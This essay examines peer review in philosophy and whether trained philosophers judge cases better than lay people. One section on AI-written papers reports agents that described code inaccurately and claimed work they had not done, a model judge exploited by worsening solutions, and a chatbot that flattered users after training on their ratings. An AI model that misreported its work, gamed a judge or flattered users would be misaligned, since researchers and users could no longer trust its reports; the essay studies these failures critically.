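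Authors who expect hostile readers write defensively. Foster, in *The deadly dangers of peer review*, quotes the philosopher Michael Rosen's complaint that trying to be rigorous can lead people to "protect some tiny piece of ground" against their closest colleagues and to stop questioning basic assumptions. W. V. Quine's "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) is a useful test case for peer review because it is among the most influential papers of its century and many readers find its argument hard to follow. It attacks the idea that some sentences are true purely because of what their words mean, and ends with a picture of our beliefs as a web that meets experience only as a whole. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran wrote in the comments on Daily Nous's 2025 post that as a referee he would like to think he'd have told Quine to shorten the detailed argument, since the web is the eye-opening part. He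 added that referees find arguments easier to engage with and make more precise.

Revision mostly rewards authors for satisfying referees. This often improves the paper, since referees catch misreadings of opponents, invalid steps and earlier work the author missed. It can also leave the paper full of replies to two anonymous referees' worries.

To be published, a philosophy paper must be argued well enough, by the field's standards, that specialists ought to reply to it. Its conclusion need not be correct. A journal can publish a defence of physicalism in one issue and a defence of dualism in the next, though its editors know that at least one of the two positions is wrong.

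### How often referees agree

If referees detect some real quality in papers, different referees should tend to reach the same verdict. But their rate of agreement can mislead, because some agreement happens by chance. Two referees who each reject 80 per cent of papers at random will both reject 64 per cent and both accept 4 per cent, so they will agree on 68 per cent.

Researchers correct for this with the formula below, which The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* gives as the basic form of most such measures. Here *pₐ* is the share of cases in which the referees agree and *pₑ* is the share in which they would agree by chance:

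agreement beyond chance = (*pₐ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

The random referees score 0. If they instead agreed on 76 per cent of papers, they would score (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. The agreement scores for Forum AI's experts use this kind of scale.

Almost all the evidence on how often reviewers agree comes from fields other than philosophy. In 2010 Lutz Bornmann and colleagues combined 48 studies of journal refereeing in the natural, medical and social sciences, and found average agreement beyond chance of 0.17. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) measured the correlation between reviewers' scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.36 at ICLR 2023, a large machine-learning conference, and 0.16 at a conference on computational neuroscience. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance,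 and originality*, a study of physics papers, found a correlation of about 0.4 for both rigour and significance. In that study, 86 per cent of scores matched or differed by one point on a six-point scale, but that figure includes agreement that would occur by chance.

Philosophy referees may agree with each other less than physics referees do, because philosophers disagree more about what counts as a good argument. Cooper's raters gave fairly similar initial ratings to single critiques, but a referee has to judge a whole paper, including whether its topic matters. Referees also don't normally discuss a paper with each other before they report.

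Low agreement between referees isn't always a fault. An editor might choose one referee who knows logic and another who knows Kant, and learn more from two different reports than from two identical ones. Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat to the Effectiveness*, argues that critics have put too much weight on agreement and that a lack of it doesn't show that peer review fails.

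### What a noisy filter lets through

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 papers arrive, of which 200 are good and 800 are weak. Each referee passes a good paper with probability 0.6 and a weak one with probability 0.3, independently of the other referee. The journal accepts a paper only if both referees pass it. Then it accepts

- 200 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 72 good papers
- 800 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 72 weak papers

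Refereeing raises the share of good papers from a fifth of submissions to half of those accepted, but readers still can't rely on any particular paper, and the journal has rejected 128 of the 200 good submissions. Adding a third referee who also has to approve would raise the share of good papers to two thirds, but the journal would then publish only 43 of the 200 good submissions.

The two referees' agreement beyond chance would be only 0.06. If they were slightly better, passing good papers with probability 0.7 and weak ones with probability 0.2, their agreement beyond chance would be 0.19, close to the 0.17 Bornmann found. Three quarters of the papers they accepted would then be good. So referees can filter papers usefully even when they agree barely more than chance. This supports Wray, provided their agreement comes from the papers' quality and not from shared taste.

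Resubmission makes peer review a weaker filter. If the original referees' error rates are typical and every author tries up to five journals without changing the paper, 89 per cent of good papers and 38 per cent of weak ones eventually get published, and only 37 per cent of published papers are good. Each journal reviews the paper without seeing earlier reports. Jonathan Weisberg, then managing editor of *Ergo*, noted in a post listed by Daily Nous that by the time a paper appears, several people have probably reviewed it elsewhere and nobody can see their opinions.

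### Publishing first and reviewing afterwards

Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, propose ending refereeing before publication. Authors would post papers on a public archive when they think the papers are ready. Others would comment, authors would post new versions, and journals would become collections of papers that editors chose after publication. Mathematicians and some physicists already work much like this.

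Heesen and Bright argue that refereeing takes a lot of time and delays other people's work, while its supposed benefits lack evidence. In the sciences, articles in high-ranking journals are retracted more often and exaggerate their effects more, which counts against the idea that refereeing sorts the best papers into the best journals. Referees also rarely detect fraud. Heesen and Bright add that women seem to expect harsher reviews and so spend longer polishing each paper, which would help to explain why they publish less.

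The evidence about how much work peer review takes applies to philosophy, where a paper may go through several journals. The evidence about quality mostly doesn't apply, because philosophy papers rarely report an effect that could be exaggerated, and journals rarely retract them. A similar test of quality in philosophy would need an independent measure of merit, which the field lacks.

Darrell Rowbottom replied in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* that Heesen and Bright ignore the burden of changing systems and how refereeing before publication can prevent bias. The point about bias seems strong, because a referee for a triple-anonymous journal doesn't know whether the author is a student or a famous professor, while readers of a public archive see the name first. Heesen and Bright accept that their scheme might help people who are already well known, but say nobody knows whether it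 would be worse than the present system.

### More reviewers, better verdicts

The same two philosophers, with Marcus Arvan, later argued that open review would also be more accurate. *Jury Theorems for Peer Review* (Arvan, Bright and Heesen 2025) starts from a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors vote independently on a question with a correct answer, and on average each is more likely than not to be right, then the larger the jury, the more likely the majority is to be right. If each juror has a 0.51 probability of being right, a jury of 100 reaches the wrong verdict 38 per cent of the time and ties 8 per cent. A jury of 100,000 reaches the wrong verdict about once in ten billion trials.

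Referees don't just vote yes or no, so Arvan and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. If each reviewer's score equals the paper's quality plus a random error with variance σ², the average of *n* independent scores has variance σ²/*n*, so quadrupling the number of reviewers halves the typical error. Another version allows for reviewers who value different features of a paper, as long as their biases cancel on average.

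Open review would give each paper more reviewers without more work, because every report would stay visible when the author moved to another journal. In the earlier illustration, a majority vote of 25 reviewers would accept 85 per cent of the good papers and under 2 per cent of the weak ones, so 92 per cent of accepted papers would be good.

That depends on reviewers judging independently, as Arvan and colleagues stress. Reviewers on an open site could read each other's verdicts and follow the first few, or organise campaigns against a rival school. Arvan and colleagues suggest publishing the experts' average beside everyone's average, as film-review sites do for critics and audiences, so that readers would notice a large gap. They also consider keeping new papers and reviews anonymous for a time. Even so, people might ignore most papers by unknown authors, and the theorem doesn't help with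 a paper that has no reviewers.

The theorem's conclusion is also narrower than it may appear. Arvan and colleagues define quality as what competent reviewers would agree on, apart from individual quirks, and a large crowd estimates that well. If most of the profession undervalues a kind of argument, a paper that uses it has lower quality by this definition, and a larger crowd will measure that lower quality more precisely.

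### From publication to reputation

Heesen and Bright distinguish short-run credit, which comes from getting a paper into a good journal, from long-run credit, which comes from citations, awards and a place in textbooks. They consider long-run credit the better measure because it comes from many readers who have had time to use the work, while a referee has to guess how useful it will be.

Even in the long run, philosophers can get credit for work whose conclusion is wrong. David Lewis argued that every way the world could have been is a world as real as ours. Few philosophers believe this, but many cite it, because he argued so well that anyone with a different theory of possibility has to explain what is wrong with his. Philosophers cite work they need to discuss, and a clear, well-defended claim can be more useful to them than a vague one, even if only the vague one is true.

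Citations are also very unevenly spread. In 2013 the sociologist Kieran Healy examined two decades of articles in four leading philosophy journals and found that Lewis had written more of the 500 or so most-cited works than all women put together. This is partly because Lewis was so good, and partly because few women held posts in philosophy when many of these works appeared. But authors also cite what referees expect to see, and each citation makes the next one more likely. Bright and Heesen describe the same process among journalists and public intellectuals, who find it easier to persuade an editor to take a piece once they have had a success.

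Hiring committees usually have little long-run credit by which to judge recent graduates, so they look at the journals they have published in, their letters of recommendation and the department that awarded the doctorate. Hunter Wapman and colleagues found in 2022 that, across all fields, about 20 per cent of American universities had trained 80 per cent of the American-trained faculty in departments that grant doctorates. Leading departments also attract strong applicants, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the concentration is due to prestige alone.

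An author's reputation can change how reviewers judge a paper. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known coauthor, varying what they were told about who wrote it. Of the reviewers who saw only the little-known author's name, 65 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 23 per cent of those who saw the laureate's name. Philosophy journals can prevent this during refereeing by hiding names, but people who choose whom to cite, invite and hire still see them.

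Helen De Cruz argued in *Prestige Bias* (2018) that this kind of favouritism makes philosophy harder for minorities, who already face other structural disadvantages. It also distorts feedback. A philosopher from a famous department may take the warm reception of her work as evidence that it is good, when the reception is partly due to the department's reputation. Hogarth's personnel manager makes a similar mistake when he credits his test with successes that came from good mentoring.

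### What standing is for

Philosophers still need some way to choose what to read. Easwaran pointed out in his comments that readers may have time for a hundred papers a year from a journal, whether it receives 200 submissions or 5,000. If they picked at random, they would spend most of that time on weak papers. Peer standing also lets people outside a specialism find someone worth asking.

Peer standing misleads when people rely on it instead of checking. If ten philosophers cite an argument as decisive because the first of them did, a newcomer sees ten endorsements but has evidence from only one reader. Heesen and Bright doubt that ending prepublication review would cure such herding, since anyone who wants credit still has to please the same colleagues. They say the incentive is to stand out from your peers without straying too far from them. An ingenious defence of one side in a familiar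 debate does this, but a paper arguing that the debate rests on a confusion shared by both sides often strays too far.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and his writing on AI safety and philosophical method, thinks people adopt moral positions largely to gain status. They seldom admit this, he said in an interview with the research organisation Forethought, because doing so would lower their status. Philosophers have some protection, since a colleague can gain status by exposing a bad argument for a fashionable view. But this works only when the audience can recognise the fault, and nobody has measured how much status shapes philosophers' conclusions.

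### AI-written papers before expert judges

Researchers have begun to submit AI-written papers to peer review. In 2025 the company Sakana AI arranged with the organisers of an ICLR workshop to submit three papers written by its AI system. Reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, probably enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as agreed. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference.

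People who know the problem well have been harder to satisfy. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These authors are demanding judges because they have already met difficulties that a stranger would overlook, but they may also prefer their own approach. Two papers are also a small sample.

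For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists each proposed one or more follow-ups to their own published or recent work, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They also set in advance the conditions that a successful paper would have to meet. Each of nine AI agents then wrote a paper on each of 15 problems. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, rather than the scientists, checked the 135 papers against those conditions.

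No paper met every condition, partly because a paper failed if it missed a single item, and 128 papers lacked some required file or record. The best agent, also GPT-6 Astra, passed 84 per cent of the items on the scientists' specific requirements, but that figure may be too high because the judge was another copy of the same model. The failures of honesty were more worrying. In 90 papers the description didn't match the code, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra passed every honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents failed at least one on every paper.

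A referee who saw only the finished text would have missed many of these faults, because the judge found them by comparing the paper with the code and the logs. Philosophy papers have no logs, but some of their faults can be found by similar checks. An author may promise in the introduction to answer an objection and never answer it, misquote a philosopher, or cite a book that doesn't exist. Software can check quotations and references, and a language model can look for the missing answer. These checks wouldn't show whether the paper is original or its argument is good.

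Experts can mistake an imitation of a philosopher for the philosopher's own work. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked 25 experts on his work to pick his answer to a question from a set of five, the other four written by the model. The experts chose correctly 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The answers were short, and the experts were judging which one was Dennett's, not whether it was right. Still, a much stronger model would easily please a referee who takes a familiar style as a sign of competence.

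### Referees and rankings as reward signals

A developer could train a model on an AI referee's scores of philosophy papers. Some philosophers already have AI do their refereeing, against journals' rules, according to Daily Nous, which also mentions a 2024 estimate that language models wrote 7 to 17 per cent of the sentences in reviews of computer science manuscripts. A referee good enough to help an editor may be much too weak to train a model, because its error rates change once an author learns to exploit its errors. In the invented example, weak papers passed each referee with probability 0.3. If a model learned to write weak papers that passed as often as good ones, the share of good papers among those accepted would fall from half to a fifth, which is their share of the submissions. Kenton's mathematics judge failed in this way, with its approval rising as the solutions got worse.

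Journals' archives hold better training material than published philosophy does, including many drafts with comments. If authors and referees let editors pool these archives, researchers could also measure how often referees in philosophy agree. They would need to be careful with rejected papers, since journals turn down so many for lack of space.

Rankings of AI models come closer to measuring standing. On LMArena, a public website, visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A formula turns the votes into ratings, so that a model rated *d* points above another should win about 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, or 64 per cent for a lead of 100 points. Hiding the names removes the advantage that famous names had in Huber's experiment. But people vote within minutes, so the ratings resemble short-run credit, and a pleasing style has a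 large effect on them.

Training AI systems on such approval may encourage flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, because the updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and said that this had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery.

Votes on philosophical essays would also favour the majority's view, as a panel's labels would. If 60 per cent of voters are physicalists and everyone votes for the conclusion they already hold, a model that defends physicalism badly will gain about 70 points over one that defends dualism well. A developer could reduce this bias by rewarding an essay only when readers on both sides rate it highly, much as the social network X shows a reader's note on a post only when people who usually disagree both find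 it helpful. This rule would reward fair and careful writing, but it would also penalise an essay that identified a mistake both sides make, since neither side would be likely to rate it highly.

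## Whether trained philosophers judge better than untrained people

A philosopher's standing depends on colleagues with much the same training, so it can't show whether that training improves judgement, but comparing philosophers with untrained people might. Researchers can do part of this without knowing the right answers, because some influences on a verdict are clearly irrelevant. For example, the order in which people read two stories doesn't affect whether an act in one of them is wrong. If the order changes people's verdicts on the act, some of those verdicts are mistaken.

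### The expertise defence

Untrained people's verdicts on imagined cases shift with the order of the cases, and Mizrahi, in *Three Arguments against the Expertise Defense*, cites a study in which people judged more harshly after tasting something disgusting. Such findings count against the method of cases only if philosophers make the same mistakes. According to the expertise defence, philosophers' training leads them to make far fewer of these mistakes, or none.

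Steven Hales wrote that professional philosophers' intuitions are much more reliable than those of inexperienced students or the public. Kirk Ludwig, who also defends philosophers' expertise, compared them with mathematicians. Most people have poor intuitions about infinite series, and nobody distrusts mathematicians because of that. But mathematicians can prove their theorems, so Ludwig's comparison works only if something in philosophical training serves a similar purpose to proof.

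In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (2010), Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues answered that the defence depends on a factual claim about what training does, which needs evidence. Psychologists have found that people are generally poor at predicting who will become an expert and in what conditions, so philosophers' confidence in their training isn't enough evidence. Weinberg and colleagues considered three things that training might improve.

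Philosophers might have better concepts than untrained people. Physicists sort problems by the law that solves them, while beginners sort them by whether they involve a ramp or a spring. Philosophers may likewise notice the features of a case that matter. But physicists improved their concepts by finding out which of their answers were wrong. A philosopher who picks out the wrong features may never find out, particularly if her colleagues make the same mistake.

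She might instead have better theories, absorbed so thoroughly that she judges the case of Smith and his coins without conscious reasoning. Her verdict is then only as good as those theories, and she can't use it as independent evidence for them.

Or she might have more practical skill with imagined cases, such as noticing an ambiguity or ignoring a colourful detail. This is probably the most plausible of the three, since philosophers discuss many cases, although, as Andow observed, they never drill on them.

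Weinberg and colleagues found that none of these gives a good reason to think training protects philosophers from the mistakes in the experiments. They accepted that philosophers had drawn some sound distinctions, such as the one between using a word and mentioning it. (Boston is a city, but "Boston" has six letters.) Their argument leaves the expertise defence without support but doesn't show that it is false, so researchers had to test philosophers to find out.

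### Two orders of the same stories

In a famous thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. Some philosophers explain the difference by the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to use someone's death as a means to a good end than to cause it as a side effect.

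Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared three groups of people recruited online: those who reported a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, those with an advanced degree in another subject, and those with neither. Everyone read a series of moral stories, but the order of related stories varied. In every group, people were more likely to judge two kinds of killing alike if they first read the story in which someone is pushed to their death. The effect was about the same size for philosophers as for everyone else.

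The participants then said whether they accepted some general principles. About two thirds of the philosophers who had read the switch story first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with less than a third of those who had read the pushing story first. According to Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, the answer depended on the order for 42 per cent of all the philosophers and 34 per cent of the ethics specialists. Non-philosophers' opinions of the doctrine didn't depend on the order.

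The philosophers' reasoning seems to have made the effect of reading order worse. They know that the doctrine is meant to explain why pushing is worse than switching, so someone who has just judged the two acts alike has little reason to accept it. Rejecting it makes sense given that verdict, but the verdict depended partly on the order in which she read the cases. If she were less skilled at keeping her views consistent, the order would have affected only her judgment of one case. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that philosophical expertise may partly be a talent for rationalisation.

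In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tested whether careful thought would help. Besides the trolley problem, they used one from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. When the first programme is instead described as one in which 400 people will die, which is the same outcome, most prefer the gamble.

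Philosophers were no less susceptible to wording and order than academics from other subjects. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the story and other ways of describing it, but this didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already knew the problems, had held a stable opinion on them beforehand, or had expertise on those specific issues.

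### Personality, point of view and disinfectant

Other researchers tested whether personality influences philosophers' judgements. Compatibilists believe that people can be free and responsible even if the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Among untrained people, extraverts lean towards compatibilism. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) measured expertise with a test of knowledge about the free will debate instead of relying on job titles. Extraversion still predicted compatibilist judgements after they controlled for test scores, and experts didn't differ noticeably from novices.

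The evidence on personality is weaker than the evidence on order effects, because researchers can't assign personalities at random. Warm people may be biased about blame, or they may notice something about it that colder people miss. But if personality does affect these judgments, at least some philosophers hold their view on free will partly because of their temperament, and years of study haven't corrected for that influence.

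Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich surveyed philosophers at a 2011 meeting of the American Philosophical Association. Some imagined facing a moral choice themselves, and others imagined someone else facing it. One story was the trolley with the switch. In the other, a visitor named Jim can save a group of prisoners from execution by shooting one of them. Rini reports that in one of the stories, 36 per cent of the philosophers who imagined doing the act themselves approved of it, compared with 9 per cent of those who imagined another person doing it. In the other story the figures were 89 and 64 per cent. If these gaps are real, at least a quarter of philosophers would have answered differently from the other point of view, and more if some people shift in the opposite direction.

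There are reasons to doubt these findings. Untrained people shifted in the opposite direction from philosophers and were more willing to approve of the act when someone else did it. In another study, at a different meeting of the association, Tobia, Gretchen Chapman and Stich sprayed some questionnaires with Lysol, a disinfectant, and others with water. The smell of Lysol raised students' ratings in every version. It raised philosophers' ratings of their own imagined acts but lowered their ratings of other people's. Mizrahi counts this as further evidence of bias, since the smell affected both groups. But chance often produces effects that change direction between groups, and psychologists have struggled to reproduce effects of cleanliness on moral judgement.

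### Five influences in one experiment

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Horvath and Wiegmann, describes a larger online experiment on moral philosophers and lay people. They registered their plan in advance, chose five well-known biases after considering how reliably other researchers had reproduced them, and wrote a moral story for each. In one story, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers, and a man on the pier can divert it by making loud noises, but it will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that he should make the noises, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others rated a version that ended with the fisherman being killed.

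The table shows where the wording changed people's ratings. "Weakly" means that the effect appeared only by a looser statistical standard.

| Story | What changed | Lay people | Moral philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Mention of the people saved or the person killed | Yes | No |
| Prospect | Outcomes in lives saved or lives lost | Yes | Yes |
| Accounting | How the story groups gains and losses | Weakly | Weakly |
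| Perspective | Acting oneself or watching someone else | No | No |
| Decoy | An extra, irrelevant option | Weakly | Weakly |

Across all five stories combined, the wording influenced both groups. The influence was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Point of view made no clear difference to either group, and Horvath and Wiegmann think the effect Tobia and his colleagues reported probably doesn't exist. Another attempt to reproduce it also failed.

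The shark story is the best evidence here that philosophers do better, and they seem less likely to be swayed when the wording simply changes from "saved" to "killed". But one group can pass a statistical threshold that another narrowly misses, so the difference between them may be small. One author told a reader that the researchers hadn't corrected for testing several effects at once and that the shark result wouldn't survive a correction, though he would still bet on it.

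Horvath and Wiegmann think that even if the philosophers' advantage is real, it does little to support the expertise defence, because nobody could have predicted without experiments that philosophers would resist one change of wording and not another. They also found the two groups' ratings fairly close overall, without the stark differences between experts and beginners in chess or mathematics. That finding is harder to interpret, because two groups might give similar answers when both are right, as they probably would on easy cases.

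### Epistemologists and the fake barns

Besides resistance to bias, a full defence of philosophers' intuitions would have to show that specialists' verdicts differ from lay people's, are better, and match the verdicts the profession treats as settled. The same two philosophers had earlier tested epistemologists, who study knowledge, on the last three points.

The epistemologists did better in some respects. About a third of lay people agreed that a little girl knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with fewer than 4 per cent of the epistemologists. Few philosophers would consider the lay people's answer a reasonable alternative, so this looks like a benefit of training.

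According to reference works, epistemologists broadly agree that Henry, in the story of the barn facades, doesn't know he is looking at a barn. Yet when the epistemologists judged stories modelled on this one, they said on average that the character did know. J. Adam Carter, Duncan Pritchard and Joshua Shepherd found much the same, although their experts were less inclined than lay people to attribute knowledge.

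So the textbook verdict may not even match what most specialists think when they consider such a case. This is a serious problem for peer feedback. If a student says that Henry knows, a teacher who is repeating what he believes his colleagues think may tell her she has misunderstood the example. If she then gives the accepted answer, he will take it as a sign of progress.

### Whether surveys can catch an expert at work

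Rini thinks the order and point-of-view experiments didn't properly test expertise. Most ethicists have known the trolley cases for years, and many have taught or written about them, so when a survey asks about them again, the obvious thing to do is to repeat one's old answer. The order of the stories therefore shouldn't have affected their answers, even if their intuitions were as fragile as anyone's when they first met the cases. It did, and such a puzzling result may point to a fault in the test. In 2010, for example, researchers showed that without statistical correction, a dead fish's brain seemed to respond to pictures of people.

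She considers four explanations for the puzzle. Some participants may have exaggerated their qualifications or never studied these cases. Some may have hurried through the survey without recognising the cases. Some may have had no settled view and picked an answer because the survey didn't let them decline. Others may have formed a view earlier, but it changes from occasion to occasion without their noticing. She argues that only the last would threaten the expertise defence, because the others don't concern how experts judge when they are careful.

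Philosophers often don't fully commit to an answer. In a survey of the profession by David Bourget and David Chalmers, only 47.9 per cent accepted one answer to the trolley problem outright, and the rest leaned towards one or chose some other response. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951 that moral theorists should rely only on considered judgements, which people make with confidence and which stay stable over time. Jennifer Cole Wright found in 2010 that the order of the cases affected untrained people's confident judgements less than their hesitant ones. If philosophers can also tell which of their judgements are unstable, they may be able to avoid basing their theories on them.

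But the 2015 experiment tested much of this. Its participants said whether they knew the cases and whether they had held a stable opinion, and those who said yes were no less susceptible. This is close to the evidence Rini said was missing. Researchers still haven't shown the same confident philosophers changing their answers over time, which she regards as decisive, but her explanations now look less likely.

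Rini's distinction between having better intuitions and using them better is more defensible. Philosophers' published verdicts have usually been challenged in seminars, unlike their survey answers. Perhaps philosophers are individually as unsteady in their judgments as anyone but correct one another. However, seminars rarely catch mistakes that everyone shares. Most students probably meet the switch version of the trolley problem before the footbridge version, because philosophers published and often teach them in that order. This could bias their judgments in the same way.

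### Who has to provide the evidence

Timothy Williamson argued in 2011 that the sceptics have the burden of proof because judging imagined cases is a normal part of a philosopher's work. We don't ordinarily use untrained people's mistakes at a task to draw conclusions about people who trained for it, so he thought the sceptics needed specific evidence that the training makes no difference. Weinberg and colleagues accept that training improves close reading and informal argument, but Williamson thought they had offered only "a few vague and casual claims", and nothing to show that philosophers are worse at judging cases than at those skills.

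Williamson also named three conditions that favour expertise: practice with fast and accurate feedback, tasks that divide into smaller ones, and outside aids to decision. He thought training with imagined cases may meet about two and a half of them. That seems generous on feedback, since a student in a seminar quickly learns what the others think of her verdict rather than whether it is correct.

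Mizrahi replied that it doesn't matter who has the burden of proof, because there is enough evidence against the defence. The defence requires that irrelevant factors don't influence philosophers' intuitions, and experiments show that they do. He went further and concluded that nobody's intuitions about imagined cases are reliable, because a judgement reliably tracks the truth only if no irrelevant factor affects it.

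A judgement can be affected by an irrelevant factor and still be reliable. A nurse can use a thermometer that reads half a degree high in sunlight to check whether a child has a fever. How much an irrelevant factor matters depends on the size of its effect and how close the case is. A swing of about 40 points on the doctrine of double effect is much more serious than the thermometer's error, but the trolley problem is a hard case that divides people anyway. The results give little reason to doubt clearer verdicts, such as that a miserable professional poker player is playing a game.

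Mizrahi's remaining argument is that intuitions can't improve, because many philosophers who rely on intuition say it resembles perception, and training doesn't improve perception. The sky still looks blue to a geophysicist who knows why it does. But radiologists learn to see tumours in images where students see only grey, and they can check their judgments against patients' later health. So even if intuition resembles perception, the argument again depends on whether philosophers get feedback.

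### Failing in the way experts fail

Buckwalter, who had worked on the point-of-view experiment, later came to think that such findings might fit the expertise defence. In *Intuition Fail* (2016), he points out that real experts also fail in predictable ways. Chess masters remember positions from actual games far better than weaker players do, but they lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. If philosophers' skill is as narrow, we shouldn't expect a philosopher of language to have expert intuitions about killing, and the 2011 survey included philosophers of every kind.

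Experts also misjudge beginners. In an experiment by Pamela Hinds, people who knew mobile phones well were worse than less experienced people at predicting how novices would manage with one. Many philosophers have assumed that ordinary people are less willing to say that somebody knows something when a mistake would have serious consequences. Buckwalter cites several surveys that found otherwise, and treats the philosophers' assumption as another case of experts misjudging beginners.

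Knowledge can also mislead an expert within her own field. Alan Castel and colleagues asked people to memorise a list of animals that American football teams are named after. People who knew a lot about football remembered more of the list, but they also falsely remembered more team names that weren't on it. Similarly, a philosopher with a favourite theory may read into a case the features that the theory leads her to expect.

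A philosopher may also have invented the case she is judging. Brent Strickland and Aysu Suben asked two groups of Yale students to design experiments on the same question, but gave the groups opposite hypotheses to test. When the researchers ran the experiments, each group's design produced evidence for the hypothesis that group had been given. Philosophers normally know which verdict their argument needs when they invent a case.

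Buckwalter concludes that many results used against philosophical expertise might be signs of it. He says that only direct studies can show this. But untrained people make most of the same mistakes. If the order of cases influences philosophers and students equally, that influence can't show whether the philosophers are fallible experts or not experts at all. To support his view, researchers would need to find failures that are worse in philosophers than in beginners, and also cases where philosophers do better. Some philosophers let order change their principles, which may be one such failure. His point about narrow skill doesn't explain the order effects among ethics specialists, who were judging cases from their own field.

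His practical advice doesn't depend on whether philosophers are experts. He advises trusting their intuitions less when philosophers predict what other people would say, judge cases outside their specialty, or assess a case in which they have a stake.

### What disagreement among experts shows

Bach takes a different route. He defends philosophers' theories and leaves intuitions aside, claiming that expert philosophers in general produce more accurate theories than novices do. He reconstructs the sceptic's argument against this in three steps:

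1. Philosophers' theories are better than novices' only if philosophers get good feedback on them.
2. They get good feedback only if they can recognise what would count as an accurate theory.
3. They can't recognise this.

It follows that their theories are no better. Bach thinks the third step seems obvious because philosophers disagree so much. If they could tell which theories were accurate, they would surely have settled more questions by now.

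He replies that this confuses the profession with its members. Disagreement shows that philosophers as a community don't know which theories are accurate, but some individuals may know. Jazz musicians as a community can't play the flute, but some of them play it superbly. Skill with arguments is probably spread fairly evenly among philosophers, but reliability about conclusions is harder to acquire, so it may be spread unevenly. If so, we would expect constant disagreement between those who have it and those who don't.

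This is a good answer to anyone who infers from disagreement that every philosopher is unreliable, but it doesn't show that any are reliable. Bach also says that philosophers will be more accurate than novices on average, whether the reliable group is 10 per cent of the profession or 70 per cent. That may not hold if the remaining philosophers are worse than novices. Suppose that novices choose the better of two theories half the time, and that a reliable tenth of philosophers do so 80 per cent of the time. If the other philosophers do as well as novices, the profession's average is 53 per cent. If their training has misled them a little and they choose correctly 45 per cent of the time, the average is 48.5 per cent, slightly below the novices'. Bach accepts that something like this could happen, for example if most graduate schools taught a mistaken research programme.

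### Simplicity and explanatory power as feedback

Bach proposes that some philosophers could become reliable by getting feedback from the theoretical virtues, such as simplicity, explanatory power and the ability to bring many things under one account. Whether a philosopher's theory has these virtues is a sign of whether it is accurate.

His example is Ruth Millikan's theory of functions. Roughly, a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that helps explain why more of its kind exist. A liver's function is to clean the blood, and the function of a beaver's tail slap is to warn of danger. The theory covers tools, organs, words and, more controversially, beliefs. On this view, a false belief is a sort of malfunction. No experiment shows that Millikan is right, but many philosophers accept the theory because it explains a lot with few assumptions.

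Bach thinks such virtues indicate truth because the world contains real groupings, and a theory that describes one of them can explain a great deal. Aristotle put everything beyond the Moon's orbit into a single category, which explained nothing, a sign that it wasn't a real grouping. Bach expects philosophy's subjects, if they exist, to be real groupings too, more abstract than those of chemistry but not mysterious.

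He also explains how people could learn to recognise these virtues without ever being told which philosophical theories are true. Everyone makes theories about ordinary things, such as how mice are getting into the basement. If they block a hole, they soon find out whether they were right. Over thousands of such cases, people may acquire a feel for what good explanations have in common. A few then study a field of philosophy closely enough to understand its rival theories, and apply the same feel there. Others lack the feel or the understanding, which would explain why the skill is unevenly spread.

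Clarke complains that philosophers can't observe what knowledge or morality really is. Bach's account answers this, because on it they can practise judging theories about things they can observe, such as mice. It's the most detailed explanation of how philosophers could learn to judge theories well without ground truth, but it depends on theoretical virtues indicating truth in philosophy. Bach states this assumption but doesn't argue for it. Philosophers such as James Ladyman and Juha Saatsi deny that the virtues indicate truth, holding that they may only make a theory more convenient.

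In science, one reason to prefer a simple theory is that a complicated one can fit the accidents in past data. A wavy curve through every measurement will usually predict the next one worse than a straight line that passes near them all. This reason depends on prediction, and Bach himself says that philosophy isn't a predictive discipline. Philosophers would therefore need another reason to think that simpler theories are more often true, and the real groupings are meant to supply it. Yet philosophers dispute whether knowledge or goodness is such a grouping, and Bach allows that there may be none, in which case the best philosophical work would mostly consist of showing that other people's groupings don't exist.

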